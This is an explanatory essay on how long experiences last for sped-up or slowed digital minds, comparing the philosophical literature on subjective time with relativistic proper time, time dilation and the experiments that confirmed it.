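# Time Dilation, Proper Time and the Experienced Duration of Fast and Slow Minds

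## What is being asked about fast and slow minds

The experienced duration of an event is how long it lasts for the person who undergoes it. For people on Earth, an ordinary clock measures this well enough, because human brains all work at roughly the same speed and nobody moves fast enough for good clocks to disagree by an amount that matters in daily life. Either condition could fail. According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, an astronaut who traveled at close to the speed of light and returned would have aged less than the people she left behind. And if engineers could copy the workings of a brain into a computer program, they could make the copy think faster or slower than any human by changing the hardware it runs on. Physicists have a settled account of the astronaut's case, and some readers have hoped to apply it to the program, for which no settled account exists.

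In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2025) imagines tiny probes that record all the neural activity of a woman called Simone, down to the molecules, from her birth to her death. People then use the recordings to build a digital simulation of her whole life, and they run it several times on hardware set to different speeds. Every run performs the same computations, but some finish in less than an hour and others take decades. Suppose Simone lived for forty years, one run takes an hour and another takes forty years, so the first is about 350,000 times faster than the second. How long did each run last for the Simone inside it?

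### The claim that the subject's own time counts

Many people find it natural to answer that both runs held forty years of life. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2014) put a principle behind that answer in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. They imagine an "upload", a mind moved from a brain to a computer through a detailed scan and simulation of the brain. If the upload runs a thousand times faster than the original brain and watches the world through a camera, the world seems to it to have slowed down a thousandfold. While a dropped coffee mug is falling, the upload finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails. One second of what they call objective time corresponds to 17 minutes of subjective time.

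They then ask whether decisions should be based on calendar time or subjective time. For example, a court might sentence an upload that runs a thousand times faster than a human to four years in prison. Four calendar years would be four thousand years for the upload, while four subjective years would be over in a day and a half. Or a fast AI and a human might both be in pain, and a doctor has to decide whom to help first. Does the AI come first because it experiences more subjective time in pain during each second of delay? For such cases they "formulate (but do not argue for)" the Principle of Subjective Rate of Time: where the duration of an experience has basic moral importance, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts".

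Shulman and Bostrom (2020) later used the principle in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, which lists speed among the ways a digital mind might get far more well-being than a human from the same resources. If a digital mind experiences thousands of subjective years in a calendar year, they write, then subjective time and "not wall-clock time" is the correct measure of such things as the well-being it gains from a longer life. By that measure, a rich digital mind could buy itself more life by paying for faster hardware. To support this choice of measure, they cite the earlier paper by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which gives no argument for the principle. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics whose author agrees with the principle, makes the same criticism of the literature, saying that writers notice the two times can differ and then more or less announce which one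 matters.

The economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the most detailed account of how much the speeds of minds could differ. It describes a future economy of brain emulations, or "ems", in which a kilo-em runs at a thousand times human speed and a milli-em at a thousandth of it. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed over a range of at least a millionfold in either direction. His case for high speeds starts with hardware. Nerve fibres in the human brain carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, which is one million to 300 million times faster. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds or so to react, and the fastest circuits switch some ten billion times faster.

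Those ratios compare components, and a whole mind would gain less. If a computer needed 10,000 of the fastest switching cycles to simulate one firing of one neuron, the ten-billionfold advantage would shrink to a millionfold one, and energy and cooling requirements might shrink it further. Hanson assumes his ems typically run at a thousand times human speed, while Shulman and Bostrom consider speedups of thousands of times likely and millions possible. Bostrom and Yudkowsky calculate that at a millionfold speedup, an upload would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds and a millennium in eight and a half hours. Emulating a human brain remains hypothetical at any speed, so these figures are best read as showing that no obvious physical limit keeps fast minds close to human speed.

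All of this supposes that a program can have experiences. The relevant assumption, which philosophers call *substrate neutrality*, is that whether a system is conscious depends on how its processes are organised, and that the material that carries them out, such as neurons or silicon, makes no difference in itself. Mogensen grants it for the sake of argument. Shulman and Bostrom assume in a footnote that a suitably built AI could be conscious. Bostrom and Yudkowsky defend a related claim, that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status whatever they are made of. But they point out that this does not imply that a computer could be conscious, and they introduce the fast upload with the word "suppose". Nobody in this exchange has shown that the assumption is true, and a sceptic can reply that simulating a mind need not produce consciousness,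 just as simulating rain does not make anything wet.

The puzzle about duration also arises without computers. *The Subject in Subjective Time* describes a warlock who casts a slow-motion spell on a living person, so that every process in her body and brain takes longer. This raises the same question about her experience. The cases that might come up in practice are digital, however, and the rest of the discussion assumes substrate neutrality, because a program without experiences raises no question about how long they last.

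### Lasting, feeling and mattering

Discussions of "subjective time" tend to conflate several questions. We might ask of a toothache, for example, how long it lasted, how long it felt, and how much its length added to how bad it was for the sufferer.

*Felt duration* is how long an experience feels while the subject is having it. It is easily confused with *judged duration*, which is how long she believes the experience lasted. Mogensen gives the example of someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes before, during and ever after that the pain lasts no more than five. Her mistake does not make her any better off. There is also some experimental evidence that felt and judged duration can vary separately. In studies that Mogensen reviews, people's reports of how quickly time passed were unrelated to their estimates of how long a sound had lasted, for sounds of up to about half a minute,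 although the two were related at longer durations. This evidence is limited, because some psychologists think that a report of time flying often expresses an inference. The person looks at the clock, finds that it is later than she thought, and concludes that time went fast, without having felt it go fast.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also distinguish subjective time from a person's estimate of it. In one of their examples, a stimulant drug makes someone's thoughts race, and he feels that more time has passed than really has. They doubt that more subjective time has passed, because the drug probably makes his brain jump more quickly from one thought to the next without much changing the speed of its basic computations. Their "subjective time" therefore depends more on how much basic processing the brain has done than on how long the period feels.

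A fast emulation might feel that time was passing slowly if it watched a falling mug through a camera. But Simone's simulation also reproduces the neural effects of her surroundings, so in the one-hour run she sees nothing moving slowly, and her days seem to her to pass at the usual pace. Mogensen makes the general point that any mind that perceives the world in its normal way, whether a person's, a hummingbird's or an emulation's, will presumably find that time passes neither quickly nor slowly. The feeling that time is dragging seems to require some departure from what the mind is used to. So anyone who says that the one-hour run *felt* forty years long cannot mean that it dragged. They more likely mean that it contained everything that forty years of ordinary living contain, and the dispute is over whether this is enough to make it forty years long.

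It does seem fairly secure that a speedup changes when experiences happen in the world's history. *The Subject in Subjective Time* argues from a case in which a program is talking with a visitor, and its operators slow down all of its processing while its experience somehow keeps the old pace. The program would then experience hearing the visitor's words before the visitor had spoken them. That is absurd, so experience has to keep pace with the processing behind it. The argument seems sound for anyone who accepts that the processing produces the experience, and it implies that all of Simone's experiences in the fast run happen within the hour. It leaves open whether she has had a very full hour of experience or forty years of experience inside an hour.

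A further question is whether length matters to welfare, meaning how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it. In a summary for lay readers, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen describes a choice between a pain that feels longer but is objectively shorter and one that feels shorter but is objectively longer. Some people are sure that one should choose the pain that feels shorter. He thinks their confidence is unwarranted and that felt duration does not matter in itself. A person could agree with him and still hold that the fast Simone lived for forty years. The Principle of Subjective Rate of Time also concerns this further question, because it is a rule about which duration should count in moral decisions. It assumes that an experience has a subjective duration.

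### Three measures of how long an experience lasts

Answers to the question of how long an experience lasts fall into three groups, and stating them requires some terms from physics. A *reference frame* is a system of rulers and synchronised clocks, at rest relative to one another, that assigns places and times to events. *Coordinate time* is the time between two events in one such frame, and it can differ between frames in relative motion. An object's *worldline* is its path through space and time. *Proper time* is the time elapsed along a worldline, as measured by an ideal clock travelling with the object, and it is the same in all frames.

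One more pair of terms concerns the mind's own workings. Its *process rate* is the number of steps that a given process completes per unit of proper time, and a *speedup* is an increase in that rate, as when the same program moves to a faster chip. Its *process count* is the total number of steps that its process completes, on a scale that gives an ordinary brain one second's worth per second. The three views are then:

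- The frame-time view: an experience lasts as long as the coordinate time between its beginning and its end in some outside frame.
- The proper-time view: an experience lasts as long as the proper time along the subject's worldline.
- The process-count view: an experience lasts as long as the subject's process count.

If the computer running the fast Simone is on a spaceship that passes the Earth at about 87 per cent of the speed of light, and the run takes an hour by the ship's clock, it takes two hours in the Earth's frame. The run lasts two hours on the frame-time view (with the Earth's frame as the outside one), one hour on the proper-time view and forty years on the process-count view. If the same computer is on a desk, the run lasts one hour on both the frame-time and proper-time views for anyone in the room.

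The process count assumes that the runs being compared use the same program, with an agreed cycle as the unit. If each step of an emulation stands for a millisecond of brain activity, a thousand steps make up one brain-second. A programmer could rewrite the emulation to advance by half a millisecond at a time. It would then take twice as many steps to get through the same life, but nobody would want to say that the life had become twice as long. Ticks of the chip's clock are no better as a unit, because one chip may need more of them than another for the same step. With the program and the cycle fixed, Simone's two runs complete exactly the same number of steps, and the count comes to forty years for both.

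Minds of different design may share no such unit. The pied flycatcher, a small bird, can see a light flicker at up to 146 flashes a second, while a human sees a steady glow from about 60. This difference doesn't settle whether the bird gets through more experience in a day, because bird and human do not run a common program whose steps anyone could count. Mogensen, who doubts that amounts of thought have natural units, likens such comparisons to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

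The literature on digital minds mostly distinguishes two times, while these definitions distinguish three. Bostrom and Yudkowsky contrast subjective time with objective time, and Shulman and Bostrom contrast it with wall-clock time. "Objective time", "wall-clock time" and "external time" could each mean either the coordinate time of some outside frame or the proper time of the machine itself. These writers had no need to choose, because the two agree almost perfectly as long as every computer is on the same planet. The choice matters once relativity enters the argument. Coordinate time varies with the frame, so if "external time" means coordinate time, one may well doubt that a pain has any objective duration at all. Mogensen answers this doubt in an endnote by identifying a pain's objective duration with its proper time, on which every observer agrees, and *The Subject in Subjective Time*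 adopts the same answer. An objection to the frame-time view may therefore not apply to the proper-time view.

Someone who favours the process-count view can look to physics for a precedent. In relativity, there is no single clock time for everyone, and a traveller ages by the time elapsed along her own path, whatever clocks elsewhere show. They could argue that the duration of a digital mind's experience likewise depends on how many steps it runs, not on the time shown by an outside clock.

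## Proper time and time dilation in physics

Judging that precedent takes some physics, but little mathematics beyond Pythagoras' theorem. Einstein (1905) built special relativity on two postulates. The first, the principle of relativity, is that the same physical laws hold in every frame in which the ordinary laws of mechanics hold. Physicists call such frames *inertial*. In an inertial frame, an object that nothing pushes or pulls keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed. The second postulate is that light crosses empty space at a definite speed c, about 300,000 kilometres per second, "independent of the state of motion of the emitting body".

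Each postulate is unsurprising on its own. Coffee pours the same way on a smoothly moving train as it does at home, and sound from a moving siren travels no faster than sound from a stationary one. But if the speed of light is a law of nature, and the laws are the same in every inertial frame, then someone who chases a beam of light at half the speed of light still measures it moving away at c. Einstein acknowledged that the two postulates seem irreconcilable but held that the conflict is only apparent. Resolving it requires giving up the assumption that everyone shares the same time.

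### The light clock

Imagine a clock made of two mirrors that face each other at a distance L, with a pulse of light bouncing between them. Each round trip is one tick. The clock sits on a spaceship, with one mirror directly above the other and the line between them at right angles to the ship's motion. In the ship's frame the pulse goes straight up and down, and a tick takes Δτ = 2L/c.

In the Earth's frame the ship moves at speed v, so the mirrors shift sideways while the pulse is in flight, and the pulse follows a zigzag. Call the length of a tick in this frame Δt. During the upward half of the tick the ship covers a distance vΔt/2, and the pulse covers cΔt/2 along the slant, because by the second postulate its speed is c in this frame too. The slant is the long side of a right-angled triangle, so

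(cΔt/2)² = L² + (vΔt/2)²

and solving for Δt gives

Δt = (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²) = γΔτ, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

This γ is the time dilation factor. The derivation depends on light having the same speed in both frames, so the pulse takes longer to travel the longer, slanted path. In Newton's physics, the pulse would pick up the ship's sideways speed and move faster along the slant, so the tick would take the same time in both frames.

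The derivation also uses the same L in both frames, which the first postulate justifies. Suppose that motion shrank objects sideways, and that two upright metre sticks, each with a pen fixed to its top, flew past each other. The shorter stick's pen would mark the longer stick, and everybody could later see which stick had the mark. That would make one frame special, contrary to the postulate, so distances at right angles to the motion must be the same in both.

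The result applies to every clock, not only clocks made of light. If a wristwatch kept time with the light clock in dock but not while the ship was cruising, the crew could tell from inside a closed cabin that they were moving, which the first postulate rules out. So the watch, a lump of radioactive metal and the pilot's heartbeat (and presumably her thinking) must all slow by the same factor in the Earth's frame.

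Time dilation is tiny at everyday speeds. For an airliner at 250 metres per second, γ exceeds 1 by about 3.5 parts in ten trillion. It rises to 1.005 at a tenth of the speed of light, 5/3 at 0.8c, and about 29 at 0.9994c.

### Why each crew finds the other's clocks slow

By the first postulate, the ship's frame is as valid as the Earth's. In the ship's frame, the Earth is moving, the light in an Earthbound light clock takes the zigzag path, and the Earth's clocks run slow by the same factor γ. Each clock can run slow relative to the other without contradiction because observers in the two frames disagree about which distant events happen at the same time.

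Observers in relative motion can disagree about whether two distant events are simultaneous. This is called the *relativity of simultaneity*, and it too follows from the postulates. Suppose a flash of light goes off exactly in the middle of the ship, and the crew start a clock at each end when the light arrives. In the ship's frame, the light reaches both ends at the same moment. In the Earth's frame, light also travels at c in both directions, but the rear wall moves towards the point where the flash went off and the front wall moves away from it. The light therefore reaches the rear first, and the rear clock starts earlier. If the ship has length L in its own frame and moves at speed v relative to the Earth, the rear clock is ahead of the front one by vL/c² at any given moment in the Earth's frame. The crew's procedure is valid, and in their frame the two clocks are synchronised.

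Suppose a ship passes the Earth at 0.8c, heading for a star four light-years away, and the ship's clock and the Earth's clock both read zero as it passes. A clock at the star is synchronized with the Earth's clock in the Earth's frame. The trip takes five years in that frame, and γ is 5/3, so when the ship arrives, the star's clock reads five years and the ship's clock reads three. People on the Earth conclude that the ship's clock ran slow.

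The crew agree about both readings but conclude that the clocks on the Earth and the star, not their own, have run slow by a factor of 5/3. In their frame the Earth and the star are moving, with the star at the rear, so the star's clock is ahead of the Earth's by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 years. The star's clock therefore already read 3.2 years when the trip started, and it advanced by only 1.8 years while their own clock advanced by three. The Earth's clock also advanced by 1.8 years, so in their frame it reads 1.8 years when they arrive.

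To find that a moving clock runs slow, an observer has to compare it with at least two of their own clocks in different places, and rely on those two being synchronized. Each side denies that the other's clocks are synchronized. As long as the ship keeps moving steadily away, neither side can show that the other is wrong, because the two clocks that read zero together never meet again.

### Proper time and path length

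On one matter the frames never differ. If the ship covers a distance dx in a time dt, according to some inertial frame, then the proper time dτ that passes on board satisfies

dτ² = dt² − dx²/c².

For steady motion, dx = v·dt, and the formula reduces to the light-clock result, dτ = dt√(1 − v²/c²). For the trip to the star, dt and dx differ between the three frames, but dτ is the same. The second frame moves from the Earth towards the star at 0.6c.

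| Frame | Time from Earth to star | Distance between departure and arrival | Proper time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's | 5 years | 4 light-years | √(25 − 16) = 3 years |
| Moving at 0.6c | 3.25 years | 1.25 light-years | √(10.5625 − 1.5625) = 3 years |
| Ship's | 3 years | 0 | √9 = 3 years |

(In the ship's frame the distance is zero because the Earth's departure and the star's arrival both take place right outside the window.)

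The formula resembles the one for distance on a map. Two surveyors whose grids point in different directions will disagree about how far east and how far north a road runs, but agree on its length. Proper time is likewise the length of a worldline, measured in units of time. Lobo and Pfeifer (2024), in *Experimental Bounds on Deformed Muon Lifetime Dilation*, describe the time that a co-moving observer measures as the length of the path through spacetime divided by the speed of light. When speed changes along the path, the proper times of its small pieces add up to τ = ∫√(1 − v²/c²) dt.

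A detour on a map makes a journey longer, but because of the minus sign in the formula for proper time, a detour in spacetime makes the elapsed time shorter.

### The round trip

If the ship turns round at the star and comes back at 0.8c, each leg takes five years in the Earth's frame, so ten years pass at home. The traveller's clock advances three years on each leg, six in all, assuming the turnaround is brief and does not disturb the clock. She returns four years younger than her twin sister, who stayed behind. Because the sisters are now in the same place, they can compare ages without a convention about distant clocks.

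This is called the twin paradox because each sister's clock is slow in the other's frame, so there seemed to be no reason for the traveller to be the younger one. But the sister at home is at rest in one inertial frame for the whole ten years, while the traveller has an outward frame and a return frame. When the traveller reaches the star, the clock at home reads 1.8 years in the outward frame and 8.2 years in the return frame. The readings differ by 6.4 years because she changed frames, and the two frames match the turnaround with different moments at home. Nothing happened to the clock at home. Adding 1.8 years for each leg gives only 3.6 years because it leaves out the 6.4 years in between.

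Radio signals show the asymmetry without any appeal to simultaneity. Each sister sends the other one signal a year by her own clock. On the way out, the traveller is moving away from home at 0.8c and receives one signal every three years, so only one reaches her before she turns round. On the way back she receives three a year, or nine in all, which brings her total to ten. The sister at home also receives one signal every three years at first. But news of the turnaround has to travel four light-years to reach her, so she does not see the faster rate until year nine. She receives three signals in the first nine years and three more in the last year, for a total of six. The traveller sees the rate change halfway through her trip, while her sister sees it nine-tenths of the way through her wait.

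The turnaround matters to the missing four years because it puts a bend in the traveller's path, not because of the strain of accelerating. If the star were eight light-years away, the same turnaround would go with twenty years at home and twelve on board, and the gap would double to eight years. The same gap also appears without any acceleration. Suppose the first ship flies on past the star, and a second ship, already heading for the Earth at 0.8c, copies the first ship's clock reading as they pass. The second ship's clock will read six years when it reaches the Earth, although neither ship fired an engine. A single traveller has to accelerate to make the bend and come home.

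The home sister's ten years are also the most that anyone could have lived through between the departure and the reunion. Because she does not accelerate, there is an inertial frame in which she stays at rest, and in that frame her proper time equals the coordinate time T between the two meetings. Anyone who takes a different path between the meetings has to move at some point, and while he moves the factor √(1 − v²/c²) is less than 1, so his total proper time is less than T. Every frame gives the same proper time for each path, so the result does not depend on the choice of frame. A traveller's proper time can be made as close to zero as one likes if he goes and returns at close enough to the speed of light.

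### Clocks at different heights

That result holds where gravity is negligible. Einstein's general theory of relativity, which is his theory of gravity, adds a second effect: a clock higher up runs faster than an identical clock lower down. (It also weakens the rule about longest paths. A freely falling clock records more time than clocks on nearby paths, but not always more than clocks on every other path.)

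A rocket in empty space accelerates at g, the acceleration of falling bodies on Earth. In a small cabin on board, a lamp on the floor sends pulses to the ceiling, a height h above. Each pulse takes about h/c to arrive, and by then the ceiling has gained a speed of gh/c away from the place where the pulse started. The pulses therefore arrive at a rate that is lower by a fraction gh/c². No pulses accumulate on the way, so the ceiling clock must record more time between pulses than the floor clock does. According to Einstein's equivalence principle, experiments in the cabin come out as they would on the ground, so the same must happen in a tall building on Earth.

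Near the ground, a clock runs faster than one below it by about 1.1 parts in 10¹⁶ for each metre of height, or three seconds in a million years for a kilometre. Unlike the slowing from steady relative motion, this effect is not reciprocal, since people upstairs and downstairs agree that the upstairs clock runs faster. For slow-moving clocks near the Earth the two effects add, so a clock at height h moving at speed v differs in rate from a clock at rest at ground level by the fraction gh/c² − v²/2c².

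### What the measurements found

Muons, unstable relatives of the electron, provided some of the earliest evidence for time dilation. A muon at rest lasts 2.2 microseconds on average. Many form when cosmic rays strike air high in the atmosphere, and without time dilation they would travel only about two-thirds of a kilometre before decaying. According to the centenary review *Special Relativity*, a typical speed of 0.994c makes them last nine times as long as seen from Earth, which lets them reach sea level. The physicists Bruno Rossi and David Hall measured the muons' energies and how their number changed with altitude, and confirmed the time dilation formula.

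A storage ring permits much better control. In the 1970s a group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, fired protons at a target to make pions, particles that decay into muons, and steered the muons into a magnetic ring 14 metres across. Nobody can predict when a single muon will decay, but a large batch shrinks at a regular rate, so the number left serves as a clock that travels with them. Bailey, Borer and colleagues (1977), in *Measurements of relativistic time dilatation for positive and negative muons*, reported an average lifetime of 64.419 ± 0.058 microseconds for positive muons at a γ of 29.33. Farley (2015), in *Muons, gravity and time*, gives the predicted lifetime as 64.435 microseconds. Muons at rest live for 2.2 microseconds on average, long enough for about 15 laps of the ring, but the muons in the experiment averaged about 440.

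The agreement was good to two parts in a thousand at 95 per cent confidence. For negative muons the group measured a lifetime in flight of 64.368 microseconds, but they assumed relativity to calculate the lifetime at rest, so only the positive muons tested the formula directly. Some muons escaped from the ring before they decayed, the detectors' efficiency drifted, and stray protons added to the background for the positive muons, all of which could distort the count, according to *Experimental constraints on the second clock effect* (2018). Physicists still rely on these data. As Lobo and Pfeifer explain, the more recent ring at Fermilab, near Chicago, measured the muon's magnetism far more precisely but was not meant to measure its lifetime in flight.

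Because the muons return to the same spot on every lap, the ring also tests time dilation over a round trip. The teaching paper *Two Examples of Circular Motion for Introductory Courses in Relativity* compares the experiment to a version of the twin paradox in which one twin travels in a circle. Measured by the laboratory's clocks, the circulating muons lasted 29 times as long as muons at rest, but their lifetime in their own proper time was the same.

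In October 1971, the physicist Joseph Hafele and the astronomer Richard Keating took four caesium atomic clocks round the world on commercial flights, first eastward and then westward, and compared them with the reference clocks of the US Naval Observatory. The direction matters because the clocks on the ground also move as the Earth rotates. In a frame that does not rotate with the Earth, an eastbound plane moves faster than the ground and a westbound plane moves slower. Motion should therefore make the flying clocks lose time relative to the ground clocks on the eastward trip and gain time on the westward trip. Height makes the flying clocks run faster in both directions. Eastward, the loss from motion should slightly outweigh the gain from height, and westward both effects should put the flying clocks ahead.

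| Trip | Predicted change (nanoseconds) | Measured change (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Eastward | −40 ± 23 | −59 ± 10 |
| Westward | +275 ± 21 | +273 ± 7 |

These are the figures in Hafele and Keating (1972), and the individual clocks agreed well with one another, with gains of 266 to 284 nanoseconds on the westward trip. The westward match looks almost too good, and it depends on a correction for changes in the clocks' rates. Caesium clocks of that time changed rate spontaneously every few days, by enough to hide the effect. With four clocks on board, Hafele and Keating could tell which one had changed, because it would shift against all three others at once. They found nine such changes on the eastward trip and five on the westward. A cruder analysis, which assumed a single change of rate halfway through each trip, gave an eastward loss of 66 nanoseconds and a westward gain of only 205.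 Both analyses gave the same direction for the effect. Hafele and Keating thought their final figures could be off by up to 30 nanoseconds, so the westward gain is secure, but the eastward loss is only about twice the possible error.

LibreTexts' *Experimental Tests of the Nature of Time* describes how relativistic effects on clocks have since become a practical matter in satellite navigation. Laboratory clocks have also improved enormously. Optical clocks keep time by the frequency of light that a chosen atom absorbs, about 10¹⁵ cycles a second, compared with about 10¹⁰ for caesium clocks. In 2010, a group in Boulder, Colorado, used 75 metres of optical fibre to link two optical clocks, each built around a single aluminium ion. They first moved one ion back and forth with an electric field and found that its clock slowed as predicted, even at speeds below 10 metres per second. Then they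 raised one clock by 33 centimetres. It sped up by 4.1 ± 1.6 parts in 10¹⁷, compared with a predicted 3.6. The measured change corresponds to a height difference of 37 ± 15 centimetres. This is a rough test of the formula, but a more impressive demonstration that time passes measurably faster a foot higher up.

*Test of Time Dilation Using Stored Li+ Ions as Clocks* (Botermann, Bing and colleagues, 2014) reports one of the most precise tests of time dilation due to motion. The experimenters circulated lithium ions at 0.338c in a ring at Darmstadt and shone one laser at them from behind and another head-on. An ion absorbs light only if the frequency is right in its own frame. In that frame, the frequency of the light from behind is multiplied by γ(1 − v/c), and that of the light from the front by γ(1 + v/c). The product of these factors is γ²(1 − v²/c²), which is exactly 1 if Einstein's γ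 is correct. The product of the two laser frequencies that excite the ions should therefore equal the product of the ion's two natural frequencies at rest, which the experimenters can check without knowing the ions' exact speed. They confirmed the formula for γ to 2.3 parts in a billion.

Herbert Ives and G. R. Stilwell pioneered the method in 1938 with hydrogen moving at half a per cent of the speed of light. According to the historical study *The interpretations by experimenters of experiments on 'time dilation'*, they carried out a test that Einstein had proposed in 1907, and Ives opposed relativity.

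Gravitational time dilation is harder to test this precisely. Robert Pound, Glen Rebka and Joseph Snider made the first measurements of the underlying frequency shift in the early 1960s, according to the review *Transportable Optical Lattice Clocks and General Relativity* (2025). The best ground-based test so far is by Nosske, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2026), in *Test of gravitational redshift by optical clocks at different latitudes*. They put a transportable strontium clock in a trailer at Garching, near Munich, and compared it over 940 kilometres of optical fibre with a clock in Braunschweig, in northern Germany.

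Garching is about 400 metres higher than Braunschweig and four degrees closer to the equator. Because the Earth bulges at the equator, Garching is also farther from the Earth's centre than its height above sea level suggests, and the difference in gravity alone should make its clock gain 11.0 nanoseconds a day on Braunschweig's. But the Earth's rotation carries Garching at about 310 metres per second and Braunschweig at 285, which should make the Garching clock lose 7.2 nanoseconds a day. The predicted net gain is 3.7723 nanoseconds a day, and the measured gain was 3.7728, with a combined uncertainty of about 0.0005. The cancellation helped the experimenters, because the gravitational effect they wanted to test was almost three times as large as the net difference they had to measure.

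The result confirms the gravitational formula to 4.6 parts in 100,000, twice as precisely as an earlier comparison at the Tokyo Skytree tower. Clocks on Galileo navigation satellites in elliptical orbits have confirmed it more precisely still, to 2.5 parts in 100,000. The Garching test takes the effect of motion as known. This is reasonable, since optical clock comparisons cited by Nosske and colleagues have limited any error in that part of the theory about twice as tightly as the lithium experiment did.

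### What relativity denies and what it keeps

In relativity, there is no single time order for all events, and two frames that order the same events differently can both be correct. Suppose that the ship in the earlier example reaches its star when the clock there reads five years, and that someone on Earth gets a headache in year four. In the Earth's frame, the headache comes a year before the arrival. In the outward-bound ship's frame, it comes more than three and a half years after the arrival.

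Frames can disagree about the order of two events only when light could not get from one to the other. If the events are separated by a time Δt and a distance Δx in one frame, then in a frame moving at speed v the time between them is γ(Δt − vΔx/c²). Since v is always less than c, the sign can change only when Δx is greater than cΔt. No frame therefore puts an effect before its cause. In the example, a signal that leaves the Earth in year one reaches the star just as the ship does, and a signal sent from the star at that moment gets back in year nine. Everything that happens on Earth before year one therefore precedes the arrival in every frame, and everything after year nine follows it. Only events on Earth in the eight years between lack an agreed order relative to the arrival.

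In relativity, the duration between two events also depends on the frame of reference. Suppose the traveller has a headache on the way out that lasts an hour by her watch. In the Earth's frame it lasts an hour and 40 minutes. In a frame that moves past her fast enough it lasts a year, and there is no upper limit. Her watch shows the shortest of these times, because her own frame is the only one in which the headache starts and ends in the same place. Anyone who holds the frame-time view of experience must therefore choose a frame, and special relativity gives no reason to prefer one inertial frame to another.

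In relativity, all frames agree that one hour passed on her watch, just as they agree that one twin aged ten years and the other six.

Strictly speaking, proper time belongs to a worldline, and a body contains many of them. When a person stands, her head ages slightly faster than her feet because it is higher. The top and bottom of a brain, about ten centimetres apart, would differ in age by less than 30 nanoseconds after eighty upright years, so one worldline per person is accurate enough for human beings.

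## Why a traveller's experience is expected to follow proper time

Physicists have tested time dilation on muons, lithium ions and atomic clocks. No one has tested it on a mind, and space travel so far has given no real opportunity. A space station 400 kilometres up orbits the Earth at about 7.7 kilometres per second. By the formula for clocks near the Earth moving much slower than light, its speed slows its clocks by 3.3 parts in ten billion relative to a clock on the ground, and its height speeds them up by 0.4 parts in ten billion. The net loss is about nine milliseconds a year. An astronaut who spent a thousand days on board would come home 25 milliseconds younger than if she had stayed on the ground, and even ten years in orbit, longer than anyone has spent there, would make a difference of less than a tenth of a second.

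She could not feel this, because she falls behind the ground by only 25 microseconds a day and a single neuron needs 20 milliseconds or so to react. Physicists would not expect her to feel a larger difference either. On the standard account, the twin who flies to a star at 0.8c and comes back four years younger than her sibling finds the trip ordinary, because her watch, pulse and thoughts all stay in time with one another. The claim about her thoughts is a prediction about experience, and the evidence for it is indirect, since it is inferred from how clocks behave.

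### From clocks to minds

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Same laws: every physical process in the traveller's body obeys laws that are the same in all steadily moving frames.
- Dependence: those processes fix what she experiences.
- Conclusion: she has the same experiences per unit of proper time as she would have at home.

The same-laws premise applies Einstein's principle of relativity to a body. *The Theory of Relativity* (Einstein, 1911), a lecture given in Zurich, illustrates the principle with two physicists in fully equipped laboratories, one in an open field and the other in a steadily moving railway carriage, who discover the same laws of nature. The principle makes no exception for tissue, and a brain runs on chemistry and electricity, like much of the equipment in the carriage.

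Suppose that, once the ship is cruising, the traveller's brain is in the same state relative to the ship as it was in dock. Since the laws of physics are the same in the ship's frame, her brain will pass through the same later states in the same order, with the same intervals between them by the ship's clock. If she took half a second to recall a name in dock, recalling it at 0.8c takes her half a second by the ship's clock and 0.83 seconds in the Earth's frame.

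The physics already implies that she comes home with a younger body. A conclusion about her mind also needs the dependence premise, which is that if two stretches of brain activity match in every respect, so do the experiences that go with them. The ship's clock records three years on the way to the star, and her brain goes through three years' worth of activity in that time, so she has three years' worth of experience. She has another three years' worth on the way back, while her sister at home has ten years' worth over the whole trip.

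The same-laws premise covers only steady motion, and a single traveller cannot come home without changing velocity. A violent enough turn would stop a pendulum clock or kill her, but the turn can be gentle. A ship accelerating at g would need roughly a year to get near the speed of light, and its crew would feel their ordinary weight the whole time. By the equivalence principle, their bodies would work as they do on the ground. The physicist Arnold Sommerfeld pointed out in 1913 that adding up proper time along an accelerated path requires an extra assumption, that a clock's rate depends only on its speed at each moment, which he called unprovable. Einstein and Max von Laue, among others, had an answer that also works for minds. A turnaround has only a finite effect on a clock, so if the cruise is long enough, that effect is negligible next to the effect of the cruise.

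A supporting argument works by contradiction. If the traveller's thoughts kept pace with clocks on Earth while her watch kept ship's time, then at 0.8c she would think a hundred seconds' worth of thoughts for every minute on her watch. The watch would seem slow to her, and she could calculate her speed from the discrepancy. The ratio of 5/3 would equal γ, giving v = c√(1 − 1/γ²) = 0.8c. She would have detected her own steady motion from inside a closed cabin, which the principle of relativity rules out. It is also hard to see why her thoughts should keep pace with clocks on Earth rather than those on any other passing ship.

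Even if thoughts lie outside physics, the principle of relativity rules out any mismatch between a traveller's thoughts and her watch that she could act on. Suppose she presses a button each time she has silently counted to sixty. In dock she presses it about once a minute. If her thoughts outran her watch in flight and she could act on them, she would press it every 36 seconds by the ship's clock, and a machine in the cabin could record this physical violation of the principle. Someone who wanted to keep both the mismatch and the principle would have to say that she feels the mismatch but can never act on it. She would press the button once a minute and write in her log that her watch and her thoughts were in step, while experiencing something else. Nobody could ever have a reason to believe this, although it is impossible to refute.

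### Einstein's organism and Langevin's traveller

Einstein's first paper on relativity predicted that a clock carried round a closed path would return showing less time than one that stayed behind. He extended this to living things in a lecture in Zurich on 16 January 1911. An organism in a box, he said, could be made to return from a flight of any length in almost the same condition, when the organisms left behind had long since given way to new generations. If it travelled at close to the speed of light, the long journey would be a mere instant for it. The wording is probably reliable, because the printed text comes from shorthand notes that Einstein later checked, according to the editors' notes to *The Theory of Relativity* in the Einstein Papers. Two members of the audience, Rudolf Lämmel and Fritz Müller, wrote newspaper articles that year in which Einstein also spoke of human travellers.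 In Müller's version, the travellers hardly age and come home to old men with grey beards.

In his remark about the organism, Einstein makes two claims within two sentences. The first, that the organism returns in almost the same condition, is about its body, and the same-laws premise is enough to support it. The second, that the journey was an instant *for the organism*, sounds like a claim about what the journey was like. If so, it also needs the dependence premise.

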